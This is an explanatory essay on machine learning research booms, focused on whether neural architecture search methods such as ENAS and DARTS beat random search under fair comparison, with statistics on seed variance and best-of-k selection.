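# What machine learning's research booms left behind, and how booms in alignment methods compare

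## What a research boom is and how its claims can be tested

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its research moves in bursts, called research booms, in which one group publishes a method that does well on a familiar task and other groups publish hundreds of variations over the next few years. Four well-known booms concerned neural architecture search (a program designs the network), capsule networks (groups of units track the parts of an object), generative adversarial networks (one network trains by trying to fool another) and contrastive self-supervised learning (a network learns from unlabelled data by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones).

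Many researchers were available to work on these booms because the whole field was growing. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) report in *HARK Side of Deep Learning* that papers on deep neural networks rose from 1% of accepted papers at a leading computer vision conference in 2013 to 25% in 2017.

Almost every paper in a boom claims that its variant scores higher than a baseline, an older or simpler method. Testing this claim requires a fair comparison, which means rerunning the competing methods with the same data, network, training recipe and tuning effort, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

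### The basic terms

A neural network is a large number of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the sum is −2.0 and the function turns it into about 0.12, which goes on to the next layer. The architecture is how many layers there are, how wide they are, and what connects to what. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. During training, the network processes small batches of examples, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss.

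Hyperparameters are settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the network. Good values are hard to guess, so researchers try many and keep the best. The number of tries is the tuning budget. The random seed is a number that initializes the random number generator, which typically sets the network's starting weights, among other things. Repeating the same training with a different seed gives a slightly different network and score.

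A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarking as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting people do anything they like with the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. Careful researchers also hold back a third portion, the validation set, to choose hyperparameters.

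### Weak baselines, unequal budgets and single runs

A new method can easily seem better than an old one if the old one is badly tuned, even when nobody intends this. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, studied networks that read text word by word, for which the standard design was the LSTM of 1997. On a small benchmark called the Penn Treebank, the best earlier LSTM in their table had a perplexity of 69.0 (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better). A newer design, the Recurrent Highway Network, had a published score of 65.4. When Melis and colleagues gave both designs the same number of weights and the same automatic tuner, the newer network improved to 62.2 and the LSTM to 58.3, which put the older design ahead.

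So a lead of 3.6 points became a deficit of 3.9, and the authors consider a gap of 1.0 statistically robust on this data. They attribute the reversal to inventors tuning a new design heavily while they develop it, without giving the baseline the same attention. They concede that their set-up might favour LSTMs, and on a third dataset, of Wikipedia text, the two designs performed almost equally well.

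Even when researchers tune methods in good faith, which one wins can depend on how many trials they run. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) compared logistic regression, an old linear method, with a convolutional neural network at judging the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 random trials each, but the neural network did better with more. A paper that reports only the final scores leaves out the number of trials, which readers need to know to judge which method is better.

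This problem persists in more recent work. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of programs that learn to act, reports that rankings on continuous-control tasks still changed with the tuning budget after scores had begun to level off. Nominally equal budgets may also differ in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison in which three automated machine learning systems received the same time limit. Two treated it as a hard stop, but the authors' own system used it as a loop guard, checked only before each iteration, so it could run past the limit.

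Chance also affects results. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) trained one network 500 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 77.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points. The runs ranged from 76.03% to 79.64%, so someone who trained the network only once could have gotten either result.

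*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) traces the habit of running an experiment only once to the days when computing power was scarce and a single result was better than none. Running an experiment enough times still takes a lot of computing power. Bao and Bindschaedler quote a rule of thumb that calls for about 16 × (s/Δ)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gain to be established, so halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. For a half-point gain on their network, that means about 30 runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, gives 16 seeds per method for a gain of 5 points and 99 for a gain of 2, figures that fit a spread of about 5 points between runs.

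Varying the seed also captures only part of the variation due to chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation on five tasks. The largest was the random selection of examples for the training and test data; the starting weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance. The total variation was of the same order of magnitude as the published improvements on the same benchmarks.

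Some teams discover this about their own work. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes how its authors ranked training recipes by single scores, then reran one recipe with new seeds and found that they "had been reporting differences finer than our ruler could resolve."

### The best of k equal methods

Luck does more damage when somebody picks the winner. Suppose that k methods are exactly equally good, and that each one's score is a random draw from a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. The chance that all k scores fall below some level x is the chance that one does, multiplied by itself k times. From this it follows that the highest of the k scores has an expected value of m + c·s, with

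c = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. A table of these values from the University of Washington covers small k. For k = 100, Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives an expected distance of 5.015 s between the lowest and the highest draw, and since the curve is symmetric, the highest sits half of that above the average. The last column below applies the multipliers to the CIFAR-10 network with its average of 77.56% and s of 0.68.

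| Equal methods tried | Expected best, above the average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 77.6% |
| 2 | 0.56 s | 77.9% |
| 8 | 1.42 s | 78.5% |
| 20 | 1.87 s | 78.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 s | 79.3% |

Taking the best of eight tries adds almost a full point of accuracy, and taking the best of a hundred adds 1.7 points, without any real improvement. For 500 draws the formula gives about 3.0 s, or 79.6%, close to the 79.64% scored by the best of the 500 real runs.

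The k tries can all happen in one laboratory. Gencoglu and colleagues describe "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, in which students modify a network by trial and error until it scores higher, then devise an explanation. Booms are special because the tries can also be spread over a whole field. If a hundred groups each honestly try one variant once, and only the groups with high scores write them up, the literature fills with gains of two standard deviations. Journals and conferences prefer positive results, so the losing runs go unpublished.

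Selective reporting can mislead significance tests. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated a researcher who runs one method ten times, reports the three best runs as a "new" method, and compares them with three random runs of the same method. Under a common informal check, a method counts as better if the gap exceeds the two standard deviations combined. The "new" method passed this check in 345 of 1,000 trials. It passed a paired t-test in 141, compared with about 50 if the runs had been selected honestly.

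A current example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous AI models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for a company with its own models on the board. They also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there shortly before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would still, on average, be 2.0 standard deviations above the mean by chance. The Arena disputed several of the study's other figures, but on this point it replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main complaint, which is that a company can choose which model to release by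 its score and withdraw the rest without anyone seeing their scores, and he seems right.

The arithmetic assumes equally good methods. When candidates differ in quality, as real ones do, the top score partly reflects that quality, and luck accounts for a smaller share of it. Melis and colleagues measured the effect of luck by retraining their winning configurations with new seeds. After searches of on the order of a thousand trials or more, the winners' scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. Rerunning the winner is also the fix that takes the least compute, and it works because the new runs played no part in the selection.

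### Several changes at once

A gain can pass all of these checks and still be credited to the wrong cause. New methods usually combine several changes, such as a new layer, a longer training schedule and more varied training images. Nobody can tell which change produced the gain without an ablation, which removes one at a time and measures how much performance drops.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt listed four bad habits of the field: failing to identify the sources of empirical gains, presenting speculation as explanation, using mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies, and using language loosely. Their explanation of the first habit starts with peer review. Reviewers reward technical novelty, so researchers present a complicated new model even where the gain came from careful tuning, better data preparation or a cleverer statement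 of the problem. Their main example is the LSTM result, where they think the community would have learned more from the details of the tuning than from the new architectures. They add that a paper combining several improvements looks like more work, when the researchers have done too little because they skipped the experiments that test each improvement separately.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" speculates that the causes of these trends include the field's rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers, and attention from press and investors. It advises reviewers to ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" By that test, a paper with one simple idea and two honestly reported negative results should be rated above one that combines three ideas without testing them separately. "Troubling Trends" also calls ablation neither necessary nor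 sufficient for understanding a method.

Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 methods for training networks without exposing private data, each presented by its authors as the best available. They obtained results consistent with the original papers for all 11, but only 7 fully delivered the promised gains on new datasets and architectures. Problems among the other 4 included missing ablations, narrow sets of tasks and results from a single run. One of the 4, an extra normalisation layer, raised accuracy by about a point in an ordinary network and lowered it by about a point in a network whose layers were already in a better order. The standard deviations were 0.4 to 1.2 points, so both effects are uncertain.

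### What counts as a lasting output

When a boom is over, its output falls under four headings:

- A method still in use: people who have no stake in the boom choose it for their own work.
- An explanation that held up: a claim about why something works or fails that later experiments confirmed, whether or not anyone still uses the method.
- Shared tools and benchmarks: software, datasets and tests that other research relies on.
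- Noise: reported gains that disappear in a fair comparison.

One piece of research can fall under several headings. Batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, remains in wide use, but its original explanation probably has not held up. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", a change in the distribution of those signals, and other authors repeated this as established fact. Lipton and Steinhardt note that the idea never had a precise definition and that later work casts doubt on it. Noise describes the reported gain, so a method can work well even if its gain was noise. The Recurrent Highway Network worked better after retuning than its inventors had reported, but its advantage over the LSTM vanished.

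"Waste" is not one of these headings because calling a boom wasteful means claiming that the same people, with the same computers, would otherwise have done something more useful, and rerunning experiments cannot show that. The loss may be large if they would have worked on a neglected problem, but little was lost if they would have moved to the next boom anyway.

A method's failure also proves little, because nobody knew the outcome beforehand. An idea with a one-in-ten chance of success and a payoff of twenty times the investment is a good bet, though it fails nine times out of ten. Lipton and Steinhardt report that early readers raised a related objection, that a faster and noisier process may produce more progress than a careful one. The 2012 network that set off the deep learning era with its results on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, combined several techniques without ablations,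 and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. The result was so strong, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt answer that most of the checks they want take a few extra days, and that many papers behind the success of deep learning were careful empirical studies.

Both points can be right, for different papers. The first few trials of an unusual idea provide new information, while the two-hundredth variant, run once against an untuned baseline, provides very little, even if its authors report a gain. Other researchers can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. Gencoglu and colleagues observe that when negative results go unpublished, other groups spend their time rebuilding the same inferior method.

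## Neural architecture search and the random-search comparisons

Neural architecture search uses a program to design a neural network, a job otherwise done by experts through trial and error. Researchers have tried it since at least the late 1980s, but it drew wide attention only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google Brain released a paper on it in 2016. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, cite a count of more than 1,000 papers since 2020. Most of the early work used the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 for images and the Penn Treebank for text, so researchers could later check whether the search programs did better than picking networks at random.

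### The three parts of a search

White and colleagues divide architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures that the program may return, commonly from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰. The search strategy is the procedure that picks which of them to try. The performance estimate is the way the program scores a candidate, either by training it fully or by some cheaper shortcut. In symbols, the program looks for the architecture a in the space A that solves

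minimise L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a)

L_train and L_val are the losses on the training and validation sets, and w stands for the network's weights. Finding w\*(a) requires a complete training run for every candidate architecture, which is why the early searches took so much compute.

The simplest strategy is random search, which draws architectures at random, trains each one, and returns the one with the best validation accuracy. It does not learn from earlier candidates, so it is the natural baseline for any strategy that does. The final score also depends on the recipe used to train the selected architecture. New papers often changed the search space, search strategy, performance estimate and training recipe all at once.

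### Four methods and what they cost

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small LSTM, the controller, to describe other networks as lists of choices. For each convolutional layer, which slides small grids of weights called filters across the image, the controller chooses a filter height and a filter width, each 1, 3, 5 or 7, and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). It can also add connections that skip over layers. It samples each choice at random, with probabilities that depend on the earlier choices.

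The system then builds the network, trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and measures its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The cube of that accuracy is the reward, R. Gradient descent cannot work on the reward directly, because accuracy does not change smoothly with a choice such as "3 or 5". Zoph and Le therefore used a rule from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. It adjusts the controller's weights θ in the direction

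(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) · (Rₖ − b)

where m is the number of networks in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice made for network k, and b is a running average of past results. If a network does better than b, the update makes its choices more likely next time, and if it does worse, less likely.

The search ran on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once and trained 12,800 networks. A follow-up paper from the same group gives the duration as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, though White and colleagues say two weeks. The best network had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, against 3.74% for a comparable human design and 3.46% for the best human design in the comparison. On the Penn Treebank, the controller found a cell with a perplexity of 62.4, 3.6 lower than the previous record. But the plain LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned the following year scored 58.3 with fewer than half as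 many weights.

Zoph and Le compared their method with random search on the Penn Treebank. The controller's best network was better than random search's, and so was the average of its top networks. The search space held about 6 × 10¹⁶ architectures and both methods had a large budget, so this is some of the better early evidence that a learned strategy can help.

The first big reduction in compute came from shrinking the search space. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues had the controller design only two small modules, called cells, and stacked copies of them in a hand-designed arrangement. The normal cell keeps the height and width of its input, and the reduction cell halves them. Each cell consists of five blocks, and for each block the controller chooses two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine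 the results. It chooses the operations from a list of 13 that the researchers picked because they were common in successful human designs.

The search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, on newer hardware. A cell found on small CIFAR-10 images can also be used in a deeper network for larger images. The resulting network, NASNet, reached 82.7% on ImageNet, 1.2 points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. The search does not account for all of this gain, because Zoph and colleagues also introduced a new training trick in the same paper and reported that it significantly improved the results. Two years before the critical papers, they also found that random search in their space was only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, by a smaller margin than in the 2016 paper. They took this to mean that the space was well built and that random search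 was a hard baseline to beat.

Next came the performance estimate. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, observed that the earlier searches trained every candidate to convergence and then threw the weights away. Their method, ENAS, treats the whole search space as one large graph in which each candidate is a subgraph, so that two candidates with an operation in common use the same weights for it. Training alternates between two phases:

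- For one pass through the training data, ENAS draws a fresh candidate for each batch and updates the shared weights that this candidate uses.
- For about 2,000 steps, it holds the shared weights fixed and updates the controller, with accuracy on a batch of validation data as the reward.

At the end of its search, ENAS draws several candidates, scores each on a single validation batch, and trains the best one from scratch. The search for image cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU and led to an error of 2.89%. This saves a lot of computation, but the scores are doubtful because the candidates share weights, and a weight that suits one may not suit another. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) lists as limitations that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge and that sharing weights prevents any single architecture from reaching its own best performance.

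Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller altogether. DARTS stands for differentiable architecture search, and its idea is to replace each either-or choice with a mixture, so that ordinary gradient descent can do the searching. Each connection in the cell has eight candidate operations, such as a 3×3 convolution, a pooling step that summarises a small patch of the image, or no connection at all. During the search, the connection computes all eight and adds up the results, giving operation o the share

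exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)

where the sum runs over all eight operations and the α values are adjustable numbers. At the start every α is zero and each operation has a share of one eighth. If one α rises to 2 while the others stay at zero, that operation's share grows to about 51% and each of the others falls to 7%.

DARTS then alternates between two steps, updating the α values to lower the loss on the validation data and the network's weights to lower the loss on the training data. Strictly, each change of α requires retraining the weights to completion, but DARTS approximates this with a single training step. When Liu and colleagues instead optimised α and the weights on all the data together, the errors were 4.16% and 3.56% in two versions of the experiment, worse than their random baseline of 3.29%. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes the last step, which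 keeps only the operation with the largest share on each connection. The final network therefore differs from the mixture that DARTS trained, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

One search takes a day on one GPU. Liu and colleagues ran four searches with different seeds, then used another GPU-day to pick the best of the four cells.

| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 error | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
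| Controller, whole networks (2016) | 22,400 | 3.65% | 37.4 million |
| Controller, cells: NASNet (2017) | 2,000 | 2.65% | 3.3 million |
| Shared weights: ENAS (2018) | 0.5 | 2.89% | 4.6 million |
| Gradient descent: DARTS (2018) | 4 | 2.76% | 3.3 million |

The last three rows include cutout, a training trick that blanks out a random square of each image. It lowered NASNet's error by about three quarters of a percentage point, from 3.41%. The compute figures exclude training the final network and come from different GPUs. Even so, in under two years the compute needed for a search fell by a factor of several thousand, and a student with a single GPU could write an architecture search paper.

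### Random search with a comparable budget

The methods that used less compute reported comparisons with random architectures, but tested only a few of them. Pham and colleagues trained a single random pair of image cells, which had an error of 6.77%, compared with 3.54% for the pair that ENAS found under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues took the best of 24 random architectures for images and the best of 8 for text.

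In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran random search with early stopping, a standard technique for tuning hyperparameters. It trains many random architectures for one epoch, keeps the top quarter, trains those about four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 epochs, so most of the compute goes to promising candidates. Using the same search space as DARTS and roughly the same compute, they evaluated more than 700 architectures on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on the Penn Treebank.

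They also tested random search with shared weights. Like ENAS, this method trains one set of shared weights, but it draws architectures at random instead of using a controller. It then uses those weights to score thousands of random candidates and trains the best from scratch.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | 3.29 ± 0.15% | 59.4 |
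| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 ± 0.13% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85 ± 0.08% | 55.5 |
| ENAS, as published | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 ± 0.12% | 55.9 |

The most quoted comparison is with ENAS, where random search with early stopping got 2.85% test error against 2.89% on images, and a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3 on text. The 2.85% is the best of ten seeds, and the average was 3.03%. With a standard deviation of 0.13 points, the best of ten runs should beat the average by about 0.20 points through luck, which gives 2.83%, close to the quoted figure. The average for random search on images was about one standard deviation worse than the ENAS result, with a network less than half the size (2.2 million weights against 4.6 million). That is roughly a draw, which is still a poor result for a method whose selling point was a learned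 strategy.

The ENAS figure on text is in doubt. Pham and colleagues reported 55.8. Li and Talwalkar quote 56.3, and could not reach that figure when they trained the published architecture with the published code. Liu and colleagues got 58.6 for the same architecture in their own set-up. The ENAS team later released new code with reproduced results, which Li and Talwalkar did not check.

DARTS still beat random search with early stopping on both benchmarks, but by much less than its own paper suggested. The lead shrank from 0.53 points to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and from 3.7 to 0.5 on the Penn Treebank, where Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 robust. Random search with shared weights closed most of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 and did better than DARTS on the Penn Treebank. That result was fragile too. A second Penn Treebank run with new seeds gave 56.5 instead of 55.5, and the 2.85%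 error in the table for CIFAR-10 was the best of six runs that averaged 2.92%. Li and Talwalkar, to their credit, published these weaker reruns, but they had also adjusted the method's settings in several rounds to get their results.

A human-designed LSTM with a modified output layer had a perplexity of 54.4 on the Penn Treebank, better than any of the automatically designed cells in the comparison.

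Li and Talwalkar also examined the 12 papers introducing new search methods that had appeared since 2018 at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They checked whether an outsider could rerun each paper's work from the search to the final score and get the same number, which requires the search code, the evaluation code, a record of any hyperparameter tuning, and the random seeds. None met this standard. Six papers had public code for both search and evaluation, one for evaluation only, and five for neither. None had public seeds.

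This standard is strict, and failing it does not make a result wrong. DARTS failed it, yet the rerun came within 0.02 points of the published error. Li and Talwalkar found this surprising because DARTS picks the best of its four cells after 100 epochs of training, and in the rerun the cell that led at 100 epochs finished last at 600. Their experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

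*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared the architectures that search methods return with architectures drawn at random. On average, the best methods of the time did about as well as the random draws. Yu and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that sharing weights scrambles the ranking of the candidates so badly that it no longer reflects how good they are when trained separately. A strategy that learns from these scores therefore learns mostly from noise. This fits less easily with Li and Talwalkar's finding that random search did better with shared weights than without. One possible explanation is that a poor ranking can still be useful when it is very quick to compute. Li and Talwalkar estimated that scoring an architecture on CIFAR-10 took 0.8 minutes with shared weights, 19 minutes with early stopping, and four hours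 in the DARTS paper's random baseline.

### Eight methods against the average architecture

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used random sampling, an even weaker baseline than random search. Random search tries many architectures and keeps the best, whereas random sampling reports the average of the architectures it draws. Any useful search method should beat that average.

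They collected the code of eight methods, all of which could search CIFAR-10 in under four GPU-days. For each method they ran the search eight times and trained the eight resulting architectures. They also drew eight random architectures from that method's own search space and trained them with that method's own recipe. The score is the relative improvement,

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

where Acc_m is the average test accuracy of the searched architectures and Acc_r that of the random ones. Since both sides share the space and the recipe, a method gets no credit for a well-designed space or extra training tricks. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and three smaller datasets of sports events, indoor scenes and flowers.

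| Method | Average of the five | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sports | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGANET | 0.96 | −0.48 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| PDARTS | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| StacNAS | 0.71 | 0.43 | 2.87 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| MANAS | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| DARTS | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| ENAS | −0.43 | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
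| NAO | −0.66 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −2.05 | −1.53 | −0.13 |
| CNAS | −0.87 | 0.74 | −0.89 | −1.06 | −0.66 | −2.48 |

In 13 of the 40 comparisons the method did worse than the average random architecture, and the median improvement was 0.24%. Only PDARTS, a refinement of DARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets. ENAS beat it by 0.01% on CIFAR-10, where its inventors had reported a lead of more than three points over a single random pair of cells. CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the random average on the other four datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that this happened because researchers had chosen the methods' hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, and note that no paper reported how much compute that tuning had taken.

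To investigate why search methods gained so little over random sampling, "NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard" drew 214 random architectures from the DARTS space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range from 96.18% to 97.56%. The published DARTS error of 2.76% corresponds to an accuracy of 97.24%, less than one standard deviation above that average. The sample suggests that almost none of the roughly 10¹⁸ architectures in the space are bad.

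They then deliberately made the search space worse by replacing its carefully chosen operations with cruder ones, such as plain 7×7 and 11×11 convolutions. The average accuracy of 56 random architectures changed by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the operations, which DARTS searches over, matter less than the network's overall wiring, which people had designed.

The training recipe mattered far more than the search method. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space under different recipes, from a plain one to one with heavy image alteration, extra training epochs and a wider network. Accuracy differed by over 3 percentage points between the simplest and most elaborate recipes, while the largest gain any search method had achieved over random sampling on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached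 98.15%, only 0.25 points short of the best published result at the time. When a paper introduces both a new search method and a new recipe, the recipe could easily account for the whole improvement.

Finally, they trained 32 random architectures twice, changing only the seed. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most, which was enough to change the ranking. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Changing the number of cells had a similar effect (0.54), with some architectures shifting by as many as 18 places. This sensitivity to the number of cells is a problem for any method that searches with a small network and then builds a large one, as DARTS does.

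### The best of eight random architectures

We can use these figures to estimate how well a small random search would do. The best of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of eight random architectures from the DARTS space should beat the average by 1.42 × 0.23, or about 0.33 points. DARTS's relative improvement of 0.32% on CIFAR-10 is about 0.31 points, so by this estimate, training eight random architectures and keeping the best would do about as well as DARTS.

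The estimate is generous to the lazy searcher in several ways. It picks the winner by test accuracy, since those are the accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured. A careful researcher has to pick by validation accuracy, which is only an imperfect guide to the test score, and so would gain less. (Not everyone was careful. Li and Talwalkar write that on CIFAR-10 they scored their random candidates on the test set.)

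Some of the 0.33 points is also seed luck that would disappear on retraining. Accuracy changes by an average of 0.13 points between two seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12 from the seed alone, so the seed accounts for about a quarter of the variance among the 214 architectures. Removing a quarter of the gain leaves roughly 0.25 points. The bell curve also slightly overestimates the top end, since it predicts that the best of 214 would reach about 97.67%, and the actual best was 97.56%.

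Liu and colleagues needed 1.5 GPU-days to train one final network, so training eight to choose among them takes about 12 GPU-days, compared with one GPU-day for a single DARTS search. Shorter training runs would use less compute but make the selection less reliable, as the change in rankings between 100 and 600 epochs shows. DARTS probably finds a slightly better than average architecture, and does so with less compute than brute force.

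But the 0.31 points is uncertain as well, because the baseline is an average of only eight random architectures. That average has a standard error of about 0.08 points, before counting any noise in the DARTS result. I would not bet on which of the true values behind 0.31 and 0.25 is larger.

### Why random search does so well

Defenders of architecture search have a reasonable answer to all this, which is that random search looks good only because people had already done most of the work. What matters for random search is the share of good architectures in the space, and the space's size is irrelevant. If a fraction q of the architectures is good enough, then k random tries include at least one of them with probability

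1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a tenth of the architectures in a search space are good enough, 24 random tries have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the space holds a thousand architectures or 10¹⁸. If only one in a million is good enough, even the 700 tries that Li and Talwalkar's compute budget allowed have only a 0.07% chance.

*A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls random search an extremely strong baseline, but adds that the random methods had worked in a cell-based space already known to produce good architectures. Zoph and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, had said much the same about their own baselines. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) tested the point directly by simulating random search on ImageNet in several spaces from the literature, and found that the choice of space alone was enough to change performance.

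Learned strategies should do better than random search in spaces of the second kind, and there is some evidence that they do. White and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which random search did poorly in large, diverse spaces. They also cite a direct comparison in which an evolutionary method, which repeatedly makes small changes to its best candidates, beat both random search and reinforcement learning. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also concludes that random search is less efficient than the guided methods, though it acknowledges that random search can find any good architecture given enough compute.

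*Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) made a small comparison on a different task, labelling every pixel of an image. It tested 20 architectures from a trained controller against 20 drawn at random, and the controller's were reliably better, including after longer training. The paper calls this a comparison with random search, but strictly it is random sampling, a weaker baseline, because nobody picked the best of the random 20. The result does show that the controller had learned something, which Yang and colleagues could not show for several methods on CIFAR-10.

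The defence supports the claim that automated search can be useful when nobody knows what a good network looks like. It does not support the claim most cell-space papers made, that their strategy was better than the previous one, because there was hardly anything in those spaces for a strategy to find. NASNet did beat human designs on ImageNet, but people had chosen its building blocks, stacking plan and training trick. Yang and colleagues ask why a field that hopes to do without human experts is "devoting so much energy to infuse expert knowledge" into its methods.

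The obvious remedy is a more open space, with cruder building blocks and fewer decisions made in advance. Yang and colleagues recommend spaces that can produce bad networks as well as good ones, so that the choice of search strategy can make a difference. White and colleagues note that searches in such spaces have to run for longer, and that spaces in which a program designs the whole network are very slow to search. Zoph and Le's original space was closer to this kind, and researchers moved to cells because searching it took so much computation.

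## What remains of neural architecture search

After the 2019 comparisons, many people outside neural architecture search stopped trusting its results. Some researchers responded by making search methods easier to compare. Others used search for narrower goals, such as making a network run fast on one kind of phone or server. Most of the networks found by search that are still in use in 2026 seem to have come from that work.

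### A checklist and a lookup table

In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) proposed 14 rules for papers in the field. Rather than single out flawed papers, they suggested that readers open five recent ones at random, which would very likely reveal most of the mistakes. Several rules, such as releasing the training code and comparing against both random sampling and random search, follow directly from the random-search results.

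The rules on counting compute are less obvious. If a method runs k searches and keeps the best result, Lindauer and Hutter want its cost reported as

k × (T_search + T_valid)

where T_search is the time for one search and T_valid the time to evaluate its result. By this rule DARTS cost five GPU-days rather than four, because choosing among its four cells took another day. The time spent tuning the search method itself counts too. Lindauer and Hutter had heard colleagues say that of course a method needs tuning on each new dataset, and they object that this only replaces designing a network by hand with tuning a search program by hand.

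A checklist does not reduce the compute that experiments need, though, and most groups did not have enough for repeated runs with proper baselines. Researchers dealt with this by building tabular benchmarks. They trained every architecture in a small search space and published the results, so that a search method can look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training it.

NAS-Bench-101, released in 2019, covers 423,624 architectures for CIFAR-10. Each one repeats a small cell, which, according to *FreeREA* (2022), has at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) reports that the makers trained every architecture for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times each, for a total of over five million trained networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts the computation at 120 years on a TPU, Google's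 machine learning chip. The field only had to do this computation once, so anyone can now run random search and a learned strategy hundreds of times each on a laptop, with the same search space and training recipe for both.

Methods such as ENAS and DARTS cannot use this table, because they train all their candidates together with shared weights. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) extended the idea to them with a table of 15,625 cells (five choices for each of six connections) on three image datasets. These methods still have to run their own search, but they can look up the accuracy of the cell it finds.

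These benchmarks are narrow because a complete table of results is feasible only for small search spaces and small networks. NAS-Bench-101 took about two and a half TPU-hours per architecture, and at that rate training all 10¹⁸ architectures in the DARTS space would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ TPU-years. NAS-Bench-301 avoids this by training 60,000 architectures from that space and predicting the accuracy of the rest, but it still uses CIFAR-10.

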